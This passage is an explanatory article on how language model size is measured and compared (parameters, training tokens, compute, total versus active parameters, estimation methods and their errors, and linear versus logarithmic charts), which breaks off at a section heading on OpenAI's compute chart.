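# How the scale of neural networks is measured and compared across generations

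## What does it mean to call one model larger than another?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable values that developers set by training rather than by hand. Large language models, the networks behind services such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Developers and commentators often compare such a model with its predecessor by size, which can mean at least four things: the number of adjustable values, the amount of text used in training, the amount of arithmetic training took, or the number of artificial neurons. A model with more adjustable values than another may have been trained on less text. Even when the measures agree on which model is larger, the comparison can be stated as a difference or as a ratio.

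### Units, parameters and tokens

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 4. The sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged, so the output here is 2. A network's units form layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

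A network's parameters are the weights and constants that training adjusts. Parameters far outnumber units because every connection between two units has its own weight. If each unit in a layer of 1,000 feeds into each unit in another layer of 1,000, the connections have a million weights. With 2,000 units in each layer, they have four million. Doubling the width of a network therefore doubles its units but roughly quadruples its parameters.

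A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gopher, a model built at the AI laboratory DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Software splits a text into tokens from this vocabulary, and at each position the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The usual score for these predictions is the loss: the average, over all positions in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. In symbols, for a text of n tokens,

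L = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(correct token at position i, given the tokens before it).

If a model gives three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. The loss also measures compression, since a code can give short strings to tokens that a model rates as likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore describes training as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor of a very large body of data.

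### Training and use

Pretraining, the first stage, starts from random parameters. The training software feeds passages of text to the network, computes the loss and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gopher was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, in batches of three million tokens at first and six million later, so the software adjusted its parameters between 50,000 and 100,000 times. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant.

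Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, and the software changes the parameters to make outputs with a high reward more likely. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 first on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgements of the answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. He also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Reinforcement learning does not ordinarily change the number of parameters either, only their values. But it can greatly improve a model's capabilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed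 Limit*, the newsletter writer Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine performing a billion operations a second about 18 million years.

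After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and each answer takes further operations, called inference compute. A model with fewer parameters generally uses less compute per token. A model of any size uses more compute per question if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### One pair of models, four measures

Researchers have long treated parameters, training data and compute as distinct measures of size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fits a separate relation between loss and each of them. Two models can match on one measure and differ widely on the others. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used the same compute budget as the company's Gopher model to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times as much training text.

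| Measure | Gopher | Chinchilla | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | Gopher, 4 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | Chinchilla, 4.7 times |
| Training compute | 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | same budget | neither |
| Hidden units | 5.2 million | 2.6 million | Gopher, 2 times |

Gopher and Chinchilla have about the same compute because compute grows roughly as the product of parameters and tokens. The two products differ by about a sixth, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as the same budget. The unit counts in the last row follow from the published designs. Both models have 80 layers, and each layer contains a block of hidden units four times as wide as the layer's main channel. That channel carries 16,384 numbers in Gopher and 8,192 in Chinchilla, so the counts are 80 × 4 × 16,384 and 80 × 4 × 8,192. Halving the width halves the number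 of units and reduces the number of parameters to about a quarter, as in the example of the two layers above.

Some researchers also look at the ratio of tokens to parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at 20 for Chinchilla and between 1 and 2 for Gopher and GPT-3.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, mainly because it used the same compute with a better balance of parameters and text. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was also better, at 7.16 against 7.75, but Hoffmann and colleagues give this figure less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages already. They also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the experiment did not isolate size perfectly. It is still good evidence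 that ranking models by parameters alone can put the weaker one first.

### Differences, ratios and the two axes

The gap in size between two models can be expressed as a difference or a ratio: Gopher has 210 billion more parameters than Chinchilla, or four times as many. The choice hardly matters for a single pair, but it matters a good deal when comparing two pairs. Rae and colleagues also trained smaller models in the Gopher family, including one with 117 million parameters and one with 417 million. The ratio between these two is 3.6, close to the ratio between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the difference is 300 million, 1/700 of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

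Whether to compare models by difference or by ratio depends on the purpose. The difference in parameters determines how much more memory the larger model needs. At two bytes per parameter, 210 billion extra parameters take up 420 gigabytes, while 300 million take up 0.6 gigabytes. Ratios are the natural choice when doubling a small model has about the same effect as doubling a large one. Whether abilities behave that way is an empirical question.

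People often state large ratios in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100. In general, the number of orders is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio (the power of 10 that equals it), so a factor of 4 is about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude add when ratios are multiplied, so tenfold growth followed by hundredfold growth is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

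On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences. The Gopher family has six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. If one centimetre represents 10 billion parameters, the largest model, Gopher itself, lies 28 centimetres from zero and the 7.1-billion-parameter model lies about 7 millimetres from zero. The other four all lie within 1.5 millimetres of zero.

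On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Each value's position depends on its base-10 logarithm. The logarithms of 10 million, 100 million and a billion are 7, 8 and 9, so these values are equally spaced. If the left edge is 10 million and each factor of ten spans five centimetres, the six models fall at about 3.2, 5.3, 8.1, 10.7, 14.3 and 22.2 centimetres. The labels usually show the original values rather than the logarithms, which makes it easy to misread the space between them. For example, the point halfway between 10 and 100 represents about 32, whereas on a linear axis it would represent 55. The axis has no zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it.

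### Exponential, power-law and logarithmic relations

A chart relates two quantities, and each axis can be linear or logarithmic. Three kinds of relation are common in discussions of scale. They differ greatly in mathematical terms, though in everyday speech people call almost any steep curve "exponential".

| x | Exponential: 2ˣ | Power law: x² | Logarithmic: log₂ x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
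| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 3 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 | 4 |

In an exponential relation, y = k·bˣ, adding a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor. In the table, y doubles each time x rises by 1. In a power law, y = k·xᵃ, multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, and in the table each doubling of x quadruples y. In a logarithmic relation, y = k·log x + c, multiplying x by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to y, and in the table each doubling of x adds 1. The exponential and the power law are hard to tell apart up to x = 4, so conclusions from short runs of data need caution.

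Taking logarithms shows which axes make each relation a straight line. The exponential becomes log y = log k + x·log b, which is straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is linear. The power law becomes log y = log k + a·log x, which is straight when both axes are logarithmic, with the exponent a as its slope. The logarithmic relation is straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the vertical axis is linear. A chart with one logarithmic axis is called semi-log, and a chart with two is called log-log.

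The exponent of a power law can be negative, in which case y falls as x grows. Most scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute, have this falling form, usually with an added floor, or irreducible loss, below which the loss would not go at any scale. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the excess loss, meaning the loss minus the floor, is nearly a straight line on a log-log chart. A plot of the whole loss flattens as it nears the floor.

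People may also describe the progress of the same models as exponential or as a power law, depending on whether they plot loss against time or compute. If training compute quadruples every year and excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.5 (real exponents are much smaller), each quadrupling halves the excess loss. The decline is then exponential over time, because the excess loss halves every year, even though it follows a power law in compute.

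### Generations

Many charts plot model generations, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, along the horizontal axis instead of compute or years. A generation here is a developer's numbered release. The number is part of a product name and indicates only the order of release, so the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 need not be equal in parameters, compute or anything else.

Developers sometimes release a numbered model without publishing its size. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety, so anyone who places the model on a chart of either quantity needs a figure from another source. A single model name can also cover more than one way of answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes that release as a "unified system" that answers some questions quickly and spends longer on others, so its inference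 compute varies from question to question.

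## How are parameters and training compute counted?

A developer's software can list every parameter in a model. Outsiders usually calculate the number from the network's published dimensions. They calculate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. When a developer publishes none of this, outsiders rely on estimates, some of which are based on little more than the finished product's price and speed.

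### The parameters of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each token passes through the stack as a list of numbers whose length, d, is the model's width. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

The attention block multiplies the token's list by three tables of weights to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value to add in. A fourth table converts the result back for the main channel. In the standard design each table has d rows and d columns, so the attention block has 4d² weights. The feed-forward block expands the list from d numbers to 4d hidden units and shrinks it back to d. Each of those steps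 needs a table of 4d² weights, which makes 8d². A layer therefore has about 12d² weights, and the whole network has

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives this formula, which leaves out the constants added at each unit because they are few by comparison. The formula can be checked against GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, according to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The square of 12,288 is about 151 million. Multiplying that by 12 gives 1.81 billion weights per layer, or 173.9 billion across all 96 layers. OpenAI's more exact figure is 174.6 billion, which it rounds to 175 billion.

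### Embeddings

Most of the missing 0.7 billion parameters are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. GPT-3 stores one list of 12,288 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, or 618 million in all. It stores another 25 million for the 2,048 positions a token can occupy in the input. Adding both to 173.9 billion gives 174.6 billion.

Including embeddings barely changes the parameter count of the largest GPT-3 model, but it makes a real difference for small ones. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has 85 million parameters in its layers and 40 million in its embeddings, almost a third of the total. The largest model therefore has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest if embeddings are counted, and 2,048 times as many if they are not.

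*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* excludes embeddings from its parameter counts. With embeddings included, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters. Without them, models of different depths fell on nearly the same curve, although the exclusion also distorted one of the paper's fitted laws. Comparing one model's count with embeddings to another's without can cause an error of tens of per cent for small models and well under one per cent for the largest.

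### Total and active parameters

A much bigger discrepancy arises in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For each token, a small table of weights called the router scores every expert in the layer, and the software runs only the few with the highest scores. The total parameters include all the experts, while the active parameters are those used to process a single token.

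The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the total down by layer. All but the first three layers have 257 experts with about 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion per layer, compared with 187 million in the layer's attention block. Experts make up about 98% of the model's parameters. The active count is consistent with each token using nine experts per layer, one that processes every token and eight that the router selects.

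The formula 12 × layers × width² gives 37.6 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. This is close to the active parameter count because the nine small experts active for each token have about as many weights as one ordinary feed-forward block. The total parameter count is about 18 times larger than this estimate.

The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Memory also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. According to the count in *Memory Analysis*, DeepSeek-V3 occupies about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits. At 8 bits, it would occupy half as much with the same number of parameters. A model's file size is therefore a poor guide to its parameter count unless the precision is known.

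### Sizes that developers do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the sizes of their leading models secret, but they sell access by the token, and the price and speed are public. To produce a token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. A larger model is therefore slower or more expensive to run on the same hardware.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used this connection to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the resources going into AI.

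| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Erdil then modelled what it would cost to run GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips rented at $3 an hour. He found that a model had to be far smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably produce more than 100 tokens a second. He estimated about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size, and said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet he guessed 400 billion, partly because it slowed only slightly on very long inputs.

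The method has several weak points. A price includes a profit margin of unknown size, and a company can speed up a model with better software or lower precision without removing any parameters. The estimate also depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Because Erdil compared GPT-4o with scaled-down copies of GPT-4, he in effect assumed that both models use a similar share of their parameters for each token. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share, it could have many more parameters in total and still run at the same speed. There is good evidence for a large reduction in active parameters, but much weaker evidence for any particular total.

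### Model size since 2023

According to Erdil, parameter counts grew more than a thousandfold in two years, from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and another tenfold by GPT-4 in 2023. He estimated that the leading models had then shrunk to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size by late 2024. The open-weight models of the time, whose parameters anyone can download and count, are consistent with this estimate. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 overall.

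Erdil gives several reasons. Demand surged after ChatGPT, so the cost of answering users began to matter as much as that of training. A small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla results had already persuaded developers to use fewer parameters and more text for a given amount of compute. Developers also learned to train small models to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. Finally, long chains of reasoning make the cost of each token matter more.

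As models are trained on more text, parameter count can become a very misleading guide to training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists the open model Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than GPT-3's, although it has about a hundredth as many parameters.

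Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The leading American laboratories have not published the parameter counts needed to check the first forecast. Among open-weight models, growth has resumed, at least in total parameters. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company Mistral's new flagship has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral released the weights in late October, after three more weeks of training.

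| Model with a published count | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

Between Large 2 and Large 4, the total parameter count of Mistral's flagship model grew eightfold, while its active parameter count fell by 60%. A claim that models have become larger or smaller since 2023 is therefore unclear unless it specifies total or active parameters.

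### Six operations per parameter per token

Engineers estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For each token, the network makes a prediction in a step called the forward pass. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a network with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token for this step.

The software then works backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust the weights. At each layer it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which gives the adjustment. It also calculates how the loss depends on the numbers that entered the layer, which it needs in order to continue to the layer below. Both calculations take about 2N operations, so the backward pass costs 4N and the whole cycle 6N. For D training tokens,

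C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches OpenAI's figure. For Gopher, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth less than DeepMind's figure.

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. GPT-3's training covered the Wikipedia portion of its data 3.4 times but less than half of the web pages in its largest collection. N is the number of active parameters, since idle experts do no arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵.

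The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention block, which involve no weights of their own. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* counts them as 2 × layers × input length × width operations per token in the forward pass. With GPT-3's inputs of 2,048 tokens, that is 4.8 billion operations, or 1.4% of the 349 billion for the weights. With inputs of 131,072 tokens, the same network would need 309 billion operations for the comparisons, almost as many as for the weights. The rule is accurate for pretraining on short passages but can greatly underestimate the compute for training on very long ones.

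Units are another source of error. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result. Epoch AI's guide to filling in its model database, *Estimation*, converts such figures by counting each pair as two FLOP.

### Counting from the hardware

When the parameters or tokens are secret, the chips may offer another route:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

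Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs.

The best-known use of this method is to estimate GPT-4's training compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, that is 2.05 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An A100 can perform about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have done at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At one-third utilisation, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67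 times GPT-3's. Ninety days at 30% utilisation would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 days at 50% would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, so if the leak is accurate, the remaining uncertainty is less than a factor of two.

The two methods can be compared for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published both the number of training tokens and the chip time. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak of roughly 10¹⁵. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak was only about 17%. An outsider who knew only the chip hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak, which is close to 3.3 × 10²⁴, but 7.7 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit peak.

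The same calculation gives a rough figure for Mistral Large 4. Franzen reports about two months of training on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation was in the usual range, the total is between 1.6 and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could be up to twice as much if Mistral used 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure is about the same as the estimate for GPT-4, but with a tenth of the chip time.

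Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. It makes no adjustment for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. When neither method is possible, it sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume that relation.

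### What a figure may leave out

A published compute figure often covers pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model must generate answers before it can be trained on them. For a model with N parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations per token for generating the answers, 2N for running them through a reference copy of the model, and 6N for the training update. The total is 10N per token, or 8N for methods without a reference copy.

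How much reinforcement learning adds to training compute depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a developer uses a million questions, with 16 answers to each and 10,000 tokens per answer. That makes 160 billion tokens, which would add less than 2% to the compute of a model pretrained on 15 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million chip hours, of which 5,000, or 0.2%, came after pretraining and the extension to longer inputs. Developers have since greatly expanded this stage, and Transformer reported that by late 2025 the cost of the stage was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. For a recent model, a figure that omits reinforcement learning could therefore be far too low. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, or later training of an existing model, in a separate column of its database, so a chart of the main column may leave some of it out.

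The 6ND rule can miss even more compute when a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, generating them takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the rule counts only this training compute. Erdil points out that developers can use synthetic data to increase compute without making the trained model larger. Distillation raises the same problem, and he thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models.

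DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments with designs and data. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that the big companies were putting a lot of their total compute into experiments to find the best training methods. Failed runs are harder to classify. When engineers restart a run from an earlier point, the wasted work appears in the chip hours but not in the product of parameters and tokens. DeepSeek reported that V3 had no such restarts, which is one reason its figures are useful as a check.

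A pretraining figure can be correct despite these omissions, but it measures only part of the compute a company needed to develop the model, and few companies publish enough information to calculate the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute among uses.

### How large the errors are

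Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three ratings, each corresponding to a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Each entry's rating covers compute, parameters and data together, and is based on whichever is least certain. An estimate is still rated "confident" if its only assumption is about utilisation. GPT-4 is rated "speculative" because its figures depend on secondhand reports. The calculation above gave a much narrower range for GPT-4 only because it assumed the leak was correct.

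These errors look very different on linear and logarithmic axes. Suppose an estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one centimetre represents 10²⁵ FLOP on the linear axis, and each factor of ten spans five centimetres on the logarithmic axis.

| Possible error | Range of true values (FLOP) | Error bar, linear axis | Error bar, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 cm down, 4 cm up | 2.4 cm each way |
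| 10 times | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 cm down, 18 cm up | 5 cm each way |
| 31 times | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 cm down, 60 cm up | 7.5 cm each way |

On the linear axis, the error bars are lopsided and their length depends on the size of the model. GPT-3 would be 0.03 centimetres from zero, and even a tenfold error would move it by less than 3 millimetres. The largest models, about which outsiders often know least, have the longest bars. On the logarithmic axis, a tenfold error has the same length for every model. Errors are also easy to overlook there, because on a chart that fits twelve orders of magnitude into twelve centimetres, a threefold error moves a point by only half a centimetre.

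Estimation errors distort comparisons between neighbouring models most. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are nine centimetres apart on the logarithmic axis in the table, so a tenfold error in the second would cover more than half the gap. At the bottom of the "speculative" range, GPT-4 would have used only twice as much compute as GPT-3. If the estimates for two models are each wrong by a factor of three, the ratio between them can be wrong by a factor of nine. However, the errors partly cancel when they come from the same source, such as a shared assumption about utilisation.

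An error in an estimate of training compute can also affect the estimate of parameters. In December 2026, after Kaplan had written that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov reconsidered his figures for the company's Opus 4 models in a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. His new guess was half as many chips at 16-bit precision, where each performs about half as many operations, so the compute fell to roughly a quarter. He had derived his estimate of the active parameters partly from the compute, so it fell too, from 650 billion to 450 billion.

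### The growth of frontier training compute

Errors in individual estimates matter less for a trend across many models. In *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4 to 6 times a year, which over six years compounds to between about 4,000-fold and 47,000-fold growth. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds a slightly lower rate of 4.4 times a year and attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

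The factors in the hardware method show what drives the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. For compute to grow 5 times a year, the other factors must together have grown about 3.6 times a year, mainly through more and faster chips. Run length cannot keep contributing indefinitely, since Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomical and projects that developers will reach that limit around 2027.

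The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in 2025. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that year that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, because it would occupy at least 200,000 chips. Later runs may have been no larger, or their developers may not have disclosed enough for anyone to tell. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error in the estimate for a single model equals about eight months of growth, and a tenfold error equals about 17 months.

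## What does a logarithmic axis change?

OpenAI's first three GPT models had 117 million, 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI published all three counts, so charting them requires no estimates, and nearly all of the difference between two such charts comes from the choice of axes.

### The first three GPT models on two axes

| Step | Difference | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
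| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 1.4 billion | 13 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 173.5 billion | 117 | 2.1 |

On a linear vertical axis with one millimetre for every billion parameters, GPT-1 is 0.1 millimetres above zero, GPT-2 is 1.5 millimetres above, and GPT-3 is 175 millimetres above. A dot of ordinary size would cover the first two models and the zero line, so a reader could not tell from the chart that GPT-2 was 13 times the size of GPT-1.

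On a logarithmic axis that starts at 100 million and has five centimetres for each factor of ten, the models are at 0.3, 5.9 and 16.2 centimetres. All three are now easy to tell apart. The second step added 125 times as many parameters as the first, but it is less than twice as long on this axis. It is still the longer step, so a line through the points bends upwards.

The upward bend depends on the horizontal axis, which so far has placed the three models at equal intervals. OpenAI announced them in June 2018, February 2019 and May 2020, so the first step took eight months and the second took 15. Growth was about 0.14 orders of magnitude a month in both steps. If the horizontal axis is time, the three points therefore lie almost exactly on a straight line, and the growth rate was nearly constant. But OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 until November 2019. If the chart uses that date,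 growth was about five times as fast after GPT-2 as before it.

Bars on a logarithmic axis also break the principle of proportional ink, which the website Calling Bullshit discusses in *Logarithmic scales*. Under this principle, the shaded area that represents a number should be proportional to that number. Bars cannot meet this standard on a logarithmic axis because the axis has no zero, so the designer must choose where they start. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, but its bar is 48 times as long if the bars start at 100 million parameters and 2.5 times as long if they start at one million. Points avoid the problem because readers judge them by position.

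### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Before GPT-3, the largest language model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, announced in February 2020 with 17 billion parameters. *Bigger is Better* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3 less than four months later, and that it was roughly ten times bigger. Most of the increase came from making the network wider. According to *Why GPT-3 Matters*, GPT-3 was almost three times as wide as Turing-NLG. Squaring that ratio gives a factor of 8.3 in parameters, and the increase from 78 to 96 layers accounts for the rest.

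People who follow AI forecasting argued online about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity, meaning a sudden departure from the earlier trend. One pointed out that GPT-3 was far above the line through earlier models. Another thought that a line fitted only to those models would have been noticeably steeper than the one on the chart, and so closer to GPT-3.

To illustrate the disagreement, each row below extends a straight line through two earlier models to May 2020 and shows how long the trend would have taken to reach 175 billion parameters. Megatron-LM is an Nvidia model from August 2019 with 8.3 billion parameters, and BERT is a Google model from October 2018 with 340 million.

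| Line drawn through | Vertical axis | Size expected in May 2020 | How early GPT-3 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG | linear | 21 billion | about 9 years |
| Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG | logarithmic | 24 billion | about 16 months |
| BERT and Turing-NLG | logarithmic | 35 billion | 6–7 months |
| GPT-1 and GPT-2 | logarithmic | 180 billion | not early |

The first two rows use the same models on different axes. A straight line on a linear axis means that developers add a fixed number of parameters each month, and GPT-3 was nine years ahead of that trend. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that the number of parameters grows by a fixed percentage each month, which reduces the lead to 16 months. The other rows use a logarithmic axis with different models. If OpenAI had continued its own trend from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 would have been slightly larger.

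Lines through two points are crude, but a larger sample does not settle whether GPT-3 was ahead of the trend. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) uses the parameter counts of 238 notable models. It fits separate trends on a logarithmic axis before and after 2018, and splits the later models by size. A model far above a single line through all the others may be close to a line through the large ones. The choice of axis is easier to defend than the choice of models, because constant percentage growth fits the history of model sizes far better than a constant increment does. On a logarithmic axis, GPT-3 was between zero and about one and a half years ahead of the trend.

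GPT-3's lead over Turing-NLG was smaller in performance than in size. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% and Turing-NLG scored 68.0%.

### OpenAI's chart of training compute

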